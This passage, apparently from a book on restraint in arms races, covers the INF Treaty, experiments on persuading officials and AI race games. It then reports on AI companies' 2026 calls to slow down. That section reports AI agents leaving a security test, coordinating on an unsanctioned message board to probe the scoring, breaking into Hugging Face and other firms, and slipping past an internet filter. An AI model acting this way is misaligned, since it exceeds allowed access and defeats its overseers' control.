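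If American pressure explains the Soviet concessions, they should have followed American strength. Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo supports this explanation, because he feared having to match a new generation of American weapons. But when new American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983, under Yuri Andropov, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. American pressure was no weaker then than under Gorbachev, so it cannot by itself explain why Andropov withdrew from negotiations and Gorbachev made concessions. Reagan had also softened his tone by the time the concessions came, although he had kept SDI.

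Protest helped to shape the treaty, but the timing suggests it was not the main cause. The American freeze movement peaked in 1982 and 1983, four years before the treaty, and European protesters failed to keep the missiles out. Still, Reagan had responded to the Europeans in 1981 by proposing to ban all such missiles on both sides. Many people thought the proposal was propaganda and that Moscow would never accept it. Gorbachev more or less accepted it in 1987, and Reagan could hardly refuse his own offer. Gorbachev's remark about impressing world opinion also suggests that he saw Western protesters as an audience he could win over.

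Gorbachev's own aims seem to have changed gradually. In October 1986 he was still talking about a constraint, that he could not win the race. By Brooks and Wohlforth's account, even Yakovlev and Shevardnadze did not completely give up the old view of the West until 1988 or 1989, and both thought that Gorbachev moved more slowly than they did. Vadim Medvedev, another Politburo member, recalled that the habit of putting defence first was so ingrained that they saw past it "only gradually". Like Kato Tomosaburo in 1921, Gorbachev began with a shortage of money and ended by doubting the purpose of the competition. In Nye's terms, simple learning turned into complex learning over three or four years. Nuclear weapons made this change less dangerous, because nobody was likely to invade a country that still had thousands of them.

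The INF Treaty outlived the Soviet Union by almost 28 years. It ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile it banned, which Russia denied. President Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty restricted Russia while its neighbours, who had not signed it, built the same kind of missile. By then the Russian economy had recovered and Gorbachev's advisers had long been out of power, so the shortage of money and the ideas that had helped to produce the treaty no longer supported it.

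## Experiments on persuading citizens and officials

Historians will probably go on disagreeing about how much Gorbachev's advisers mattered, because nobody can rerun the 1980s without them. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives a message and who does not. If the two groups are large, they should be alike in other ways, and a later difference between them is probably due to the message. Experimenters have reached mayors, members of parliament and thousands of citizens this way, but they are unlikely to reach a cabinet that is deciding whether to build a new weapon.

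### Giving officials the evidence

One of the few experiments to follow evidence through to a change in policy was about reminder letters to taxpayers. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazil's confederation of municipalities, which holds a convention for mayors after each election. In late 2016 they invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on research showing that such letters get more people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns and asked whether they sent reminders.

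About 32 per cent of towns in the uninvited group adopted the policy, and attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones, because the mayors who chose to attend were younger and better educated than those who didn't. The gap between the two groups was about four points, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, the whole gap comes from those who attended, and dividing four by 0.38 gives an effect of a little over ten points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as twenty.

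The policy was also easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and offend few people, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. More importantly, the mayors already wanted more revenue. In the session they learned a better way to get it, which Nye would call simple learning, and nobody tried to change what they wanted.

In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets to see the result of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their guesses towards the result, but about a quarter did not change them. The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, though probably not enough. A study in Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one in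 Jamaica but less than twice the influence on the officials' guesses.

How far people should change an estimate in response to evidence depends on how sure they were of it. In the standard formula, the new estimate is the old one plus k times the difference between the evidence and the old estimate, where k = V/(V + W). V is the variance of the old belief (a measure of how unsure the person is) and W is the variance of the evidence. Suppose an official thinks that a rival has 100 missiles, then reads a report with an estimate of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. If the official's own estimate has a standard deviation of 50, k is 0.8 and the estimate should fall to 36. If it has a standard deviation of only 10, k is about 0.14 and the estimate should fall only to 89. An official who starts out too sure can therefore reason correctly from good evidence and still hardly change the estimate.

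*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers start out too sure of what aid programmes will achieve. The study questioned 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the others were aid workers and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw two hypothetical results, and then assigned probabilities again. The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

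All three groups gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together these errors could make people expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than they should, with a range of uncertainty 31 per cent too narrow. Respondents did better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent margin of error.

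It isn't clear how this bias would work in a race, because news that a rival is far behind is good for the country but bad for an air force that wants more missiles. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of the bias among the mayors, so it isn't universal. Many of Vivalt and Coville's respondents had come to week-long workshops on how to evaluate programmes, so they were probably more open to evidence than most officials.

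### Telling officials what the public wants

Senator Borah could influence President Harding by threatening to make battleships unpopular, even without persuading him that they were a mistake. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested this mechanism on members of the Israeli parliament. They presented the legislators with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they went against the public.

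Public opposition can constrain politicians without changing what they want. The experiment is good evidence that it constrains real legislators, but they were deciding about one crisis rather than a programme that would last for years and employ their constituents.

Politicians can respond to public opinion only as they perceive it. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy specialists and officials with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The specialists and officials consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They also underestimated how much the public would respond to the views of international organisations. If they make the same mistake about agreements with a rival, showing them an accurate poll might do more to change policy than offering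 them a new argument.

### Seeing the rival's side

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) found that taking the other side's perspective changed the policies people preferred, and often made them favour escalation. The study tested, on members of the public in China and the United States, a remedy suggested by Jervis's account of the security dilemma: that each side consider how its actions look to the other. People in both countries reasoned as Jervis described, and the Chinese respondents did so more strongly.

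People who try to imagine a rival's thoughts have to use what they already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks that China wants to dominate Asia will imagine a government looking for weakness, and may decide that the United States should show strength. Imagining the rival's thoughts helps only if people conclude that the rival is, in Glaser's terms, insecure rather than greedy. Reagan seems to have reached that conclusion about the Soviets in November 1983, when he wrote in his diary that they were afraid of an attack.

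In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American competition with China, Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. According to Abbe, American observers tend to read their own outlook into Chinese decisions, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. Abbe still thinks perspective taking is necessary, but recommends a broad set of other measures to train American officials.

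*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Don Casler and Dylan Groves, reports a more encouraging result. In an experiment with 4,788 Americans, some participants considered China's or India's point of view on climate change or nuclear weapons. Doing so raised support for international cooperation, mainly among people with weak party loyalties. The result may differ from that of the paired experiment partly because of the questions, since it is easier to imagine what both countries could gain from a climate agreement than from a military confrontation.

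In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy argues, partly from experiments, that a sense of national power makes people see greater threats because it encourages them to trust their gut feelings and existing beliefs. If he is right, people in a country that is ahead may feel no less threatened. That would fit the American missile build-up after 1961, though domestic politics also explains it.

The public may also accept restraint more readily if it is presented as a victory. During the trade war between China and the United States, Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues tested ways of describing de-escalation to the Chinese public. Some descriptions made people feel that China had won, which reduced the political damage to Beijing from backing down. But this benefit could disappear when the American government used the same descriptions, even if America was the one backing down.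 Leaders who both need to claim victory at home therefore have to be careful about what the other's public hears.

### Messages about a nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons dates from 2017, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Most Americans like the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons, but their government has argued against the treaty from the start. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested the government's arguments on a national sample of 1,219 people. One message said that the United States needed nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers. Another said the ban would undermine the norms of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a third said the ban's enforcement and verification were weak. A fourth cited a group's opposition instead of the government's.

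Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and found no serious errors. They also separated the answers of men and women. Without any message, 58 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women supported joining the treaty. The messages changed support by the following number of percentage points:

| Message | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
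| Need for protection | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Older treaty's norms | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Weak enforcement | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| Group opposition | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

The figures for men and women combined have standard errors of about 4.5 points, so the effect of the message about norms is only just distinguishable from chance. The separate figures for men and women are even less precise, since only about 120 men and 120 women saw each message. Daarstad and colleagues remark that men who read about norms became more likely to support the treaty, but a rise of 2.9 points in so small a group is very weak evidence of an effect.

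The results for the two strongest messages are discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a race by winning over the public. Support for a popular proposal for eliminating nuclear weapons fell by almost a fifth of the sample after respondents heard one official argument and no rebuttal. Support for the nuclear freeze was similarly fragile in the 1980s, dropping as soon as pollsters mentioned Soviet cheating. However, the messages had little effect on how respondents felt about nuclear weapons in general.

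### Why a changed answer says little about a government's aims

Survey respondents usually answer within minutes of reading a message and face no consequences for their answer, whereas a government that gives up a weapon has to live with the decision for years while opponents argue against it. Experiments also leave out most of what officials would know. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, reran several well-known survey experiments with more or less background information and found that more detail made the effects smaller. An official who has read hundreds of pages about a rival's programme should therefore be harder to persuade than someone who has read one paragraph.

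Researchers can probably learn something about leaders from experiments on citizens, although critics sometimes say they can't because leaders are supposed to think differently. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results in which elites and ordinary people had received the same treatment, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups.

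A larger difference is that leaders decide in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, 2022) reports three large experiments on errors that make conflict more likely, such as valuing an offer less because it comes from the rival, or assuming that harm was deliberate. Groups made these errors as much as individuals did, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than others. In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), Wayne said the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea" for better decisions.

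Groups may even be harder to reassure than individuals, so a concession that would convince one leader may not convince a committee. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues asked people to judge how determined an adversary was. Groups initially rated the adversary as more determined than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. President George H. W. Bush's advisers were similarly slow to accept that Gorbachev had changed, although they also had reasons to be careful.

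Who is on the committee also matters. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents made more aggressive choices as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after allowing for the presidents' own views. The study was observational, and the result may partly reflect presidents inviting hawks when they expected conflict. But it suggests that replacing advisers can change a policy without persuading anyone, as may have happened when Gorbachev brought in Yakovlev and Shevardnadze.

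Officials can also come to trust a rival more without changing what they do, and a survey might count this as a great success. A respondent who turns against a weapons programme may now trust the rival, fear the weapon, or merely think it too expensive. Most surveys measure only views on the policy. Herzog and colleagues also asked about nuclear weapons in general, so they could tell that support for the treaty had changed while the underlying attitude had not.

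### Arguments and games about AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first experiments on how people respond to talk of an AI race. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Some respondents read a nationalist argument about competition with China, some read a warning about the risks of an arms race, and some read an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning had a clear effect. It reduced support for spending more on military AI, but it did not make people noticeably more willing to cooperate with China.

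In the payoff example's terms, a warning about the race increased d, the danger people saw in their own country's racing, but an appeal to common humanity did not increase their trust. This was a single experiment, and its participants had probably never thought much about the question. Americans have since heard a great deal about AI and China, so the same short messages might have less effect now.

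Strategy games put people under more pressure than questionnaires do. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

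Players acting as companies usually started racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority among themselves. The companies tended to side with their own countries. Several teams often reached the most powerful systems at about the same time. A bloc that was losing often took military action to stop the other from using what it had built. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Players seldom cooperated unless governments forced the companies to. Even then, trust was difficult because players often deceived one another, and stealing AI models or secrets was one of the most common moves across all the games.

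These patterns are plausible, but they are weak evidence about real governments. The designers set the game up to resemble a race, and they wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players who lost a war in the game did not face the consequences of a real one. No comparison group played under different rules, so it is unclear which features of the game led players to race.

The facilitators themselves became more worried that a race would lead to war, and more willing to accept that China might "win" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Their priorities seem to have changed as well as their beliefs, since they came to care less about who finished first. But they had spent years on the game and already worried about AI risk, so a minister who plays it for one afternoon may not react the same way.

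The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get people who disagree about AI risk to persuade each other. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and skilled forecasters discussed threats to humanity for several months and had incentives to give persuasive reasons. They remained far apart, with the median AI expert putting the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) at 0.38 per cent.

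In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the facts that divided them. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 per cent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1 per cent to 0.12. The institute concluded that neither misunderstanding nor lack of time explained much of the gap. The two groups agreed on many of the facts but drew different conclusions from them. Their views were closer on the next thousand years than on this century, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how fast the world can change.

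Campaigners describe much quicker results. ControlAI, a group that wants binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in about six months, and that most of them knew little about AI. It says more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its campaign by December.

The formula for changing one's mind can explain both results. The institute's participants had long thought about AI risk and held firm views, so new arguments did little to change them. Most of the parliamentarians had barely considered it, so one clear briefing can change their views a lot, but so can a later one from a company or defence ministry with the opposite message. ControlAI's record is also the campaign's own account of its success. It had no comparison group, and politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than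 those who refused. A backbencher also sacrifices much less by backing a statement than a minister would by giving up a lead in AI.

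## AI companies and the calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The heads of the companies that lead in AI are the people best placed to give up that lead. In 2023 they ignored a request to pause. By the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, were asking for limits on their industry and had delayed some of their own work. They said AI had become more dangerous. Critics suspected that they wanted rules to hold back competitors, or that a run of alarming incidents had left them little choice.

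### Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Anthropic released its model Claude 2 the same month, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic to put safety first, but believed they could not do useful safety research without building advanced models.

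In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was time to think about how to govern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) points out that Altman had argued for regulating it in 2015, before he started OpenAI. He is therefore unlikely to have invented his fear of the technology to protect the company. But that fear did not stop him from spending the next eight years building it.

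Anthropic made a more definite promise in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into safety levels and pledged to hold back any model too dangerous for its existing safeguards. An early test came in February 2025, when safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg, as retold in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the release although rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

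Anthropic's safety policy was voluntary, and the company could rewrite it. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level before any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". TIME (2025) quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that competitors would feel more incentive to copy the company if they saw it doing this well.

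In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

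Amodei had explained his thinking a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which described grave risks but warned against "doomerism" and against people who had called for extreme actions without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi complained that Amodei was committing himself to the race using the argument that others would go ahead regardless. In the payoff example, this means Amodei thought the technology was very dangerous but that d, the harm added by Anthropic's own racing, was fairly small.

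### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit computer security weaknesses. A large group of them left the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. They had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

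METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Zvi noted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared board, and learned of this only after the break-in.

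Other AI companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. Google said in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Employees of the AI companies had meanwhile written an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for preparations in case it became necessary to slow development of the most advanced models. This was a much smaller request than the one made in 2023, because a company could agree to prepare without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Zvi describes how news of the break-in then changed the debate about the letter by making many people more alarmed about what the models could do and how poorly the companies supervised them.

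OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models the company intended to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents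 could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so safety researchers could have learned little from them with the extra time. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable defence of his record, but it also excuses every company for having carried on in 2023.

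Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

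Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. The other companies answered the essay quickly. Altman wrote that he agreed and that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, noting that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

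These replies required very little of the companies, apart from Altman's promise about evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that any of the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. Beijing also dismissed the idea of slowing down.

OpenAI stopped more of its work that month after another incident. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Three days later news came that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably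 kept to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI had also put off going public that year.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model, and he proposed a law.

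The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was also building new computing systems to protect its model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting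 misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic was risking about half of it.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study each model before that model can speed up work on the next. He wrote that AI cannot yet build its successor without human help but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow this.

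The speed limit is one of his five principles for a law. The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and a power to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds unless they have better safeguards. He rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

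A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improved. Their reason, which differs from Amodei's main one, is that even an AI that shared human values perfectly might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. They also proposed that companies be required to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

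They suggest setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four scores 4, as does one that alternates between one in two and one in eight. The score depends on which text the examiners choose and how they divide it into pieces, so it is hard to compare companies that do this differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted this and said that perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

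OpenAI said that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards. It therefore risked restraining alone, which has the lowest payoff in the worked example. Yet OpenAI's essay does not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to one that broke them. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law because he does not think anyone should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

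### Twice as fast

METR had published a very different account of Anthropic on 5 November. At Anthropic's invitation, METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, and included unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was unsure of the figure.

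METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true acceleration. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the tests use well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and that progress on messier work may have been slower. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which people said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

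The finding shows how small the delay is. If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks in a year and ran at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46, the company would still make about 1.7 years of progress at the old pace. Progress will not actually stop, because only one stage of work on one model is delayed. The finding does not prove that Anthropic broke its word, since most of the acceleration came before Amodei's September essay and METR finished its work before the delay began.

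The 14-day rule is also mild compared with the law Amodei wants. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for a third of the time. A 60-day wait would always leave researchers at least one model behind, and a 90-day wait at least two. The legal wait might apply less often, though, because Amodei seems to want it only for models much more capable than their predecessors.

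Although Hassabis supported Amodei's first essay, Google did not noticeably slow its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down.

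### Fear, advantage or necessity

The companies' leaders may have come to see more danger. If so, they are giving up revenue and part of their lead for the sake of safety, which they would have refused to do had their views not changed. Amodei's statements fit this explanation fairly well. In January he warned against extreme measures, and by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. In between, his company's unreleased models had begun to improve much faster, which METR later confirmed, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei knew about the acceleration before the public did, so he had a reason for alarm that his critics could not see at the time.

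Anthropic had also made a larger sacrifice before either event. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead. This is harder to explain as an attempt to impress investors, since he described it publicly only afterwards. Anthropic also chose to delay the model even though it adopted a weaker policy that same February, dropping its promise to pause.

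Critics have long suspected the companies of wanting rules that suit them. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some people in Silicon Valley thought Amodei wanted to slow AI and shut out competitors. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that a law suited to companies with many lawyers would let the leading companies write the rules and keep others out. He added that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. On this reading, the companies lose little through restraint and expect to make up the loss when the rules burden others more.

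Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a commentator who distrusts Anthropic, gives the best evidence for this view. Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed a new model by more than a month to protect its weights against theft. The delay was described to investors as a business risk and, after the share sale, to the public as an act of caution. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the sale. The weights are also the company's most valuable property, so it might have wanted some of this work done even if it cared nothing about catastrophe.

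Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay came out, but this is weak evidence that investors saw no cost in the delay. Funds that follow a major share index had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, and investors had already had a month to read the prospectus.

Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices if Anthropic wanted only a law that suited it. He opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws, and says that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, as Zvi notes with approval. A long waiting period would also hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals if it gains as much from its own models as METR thinks. Such a delay would be more useful to a leader that feared being overtaken soon. It is easier to suspect OpenAI of self-interest, because under its plan it would help to write the standards, and it has proposed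 a measure that it calculates with its own private code.

The third reading is that incidents and expected laws left the companies little choice. Pausing would then harm them less than continuing, which might lead to another break-in, a lawsuit or a harsher law. This reading best explains the timing of OpenAI's decisions, since its August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and its September pause followed the agent that got past the filter. It explains Anthropic's delay less well. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and the October prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on it before the midterm elections in November made new laws more likely. But the company may have foreseen the election result, and it had been forced to admit in July that Claude had hacked three organisations.

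The explanations overlap, because the same break-in can frighten an executive, embarrass a company and make a law more likely. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to see what the companies do when the motives would lead to different actions. If the incidents stop and Congress passes nothing, a company would probably keep its limits if it adopted them out of fear, and relax them if it adopted them out of necessity. If Congress considers a law that would burden the leading companies more than their rivals, a company that wanted favourable rules would probably try to weaken it. Private records would also help, especially if they show that executives argued for a delay before an accident forced one on them.

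Evaluators inside the companies could provide some of this evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and without independent checks, outsiders will not know whether the company follows its 14-day rule or where it draws the line between safety work and capability work. Zvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. The same secrecy makes the pauses less reassuring, because rivals who cannot see a pause have little reason to trust the company, even if the pause is sincere.

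So far, the evidence that the leaders see more danger is stronger than the evidence that they want something different from the race. Amodei still wants Anthropic to lead, because he thinks a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, and he still wants the United States to stay ahead of China. He has changed his mind about how fast to go, which Nye would call simple learning. OpenAI's claim that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of it is a statement about aims, but the company has not yet had to give anything up for it. Anthropic will face a smaller test in January, when it must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If they are not, another delay would further reduce its lead over Google, which has kept releasing models.

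## The United States and China in the AI race

American AI companies told the US government for almost a decade that it was in a race with China. When some of them began asking for a slower pace in 2026, the government still believed it was in a race. That year President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents, but neither offered to develop AI more slowly.

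### How the race became American policy

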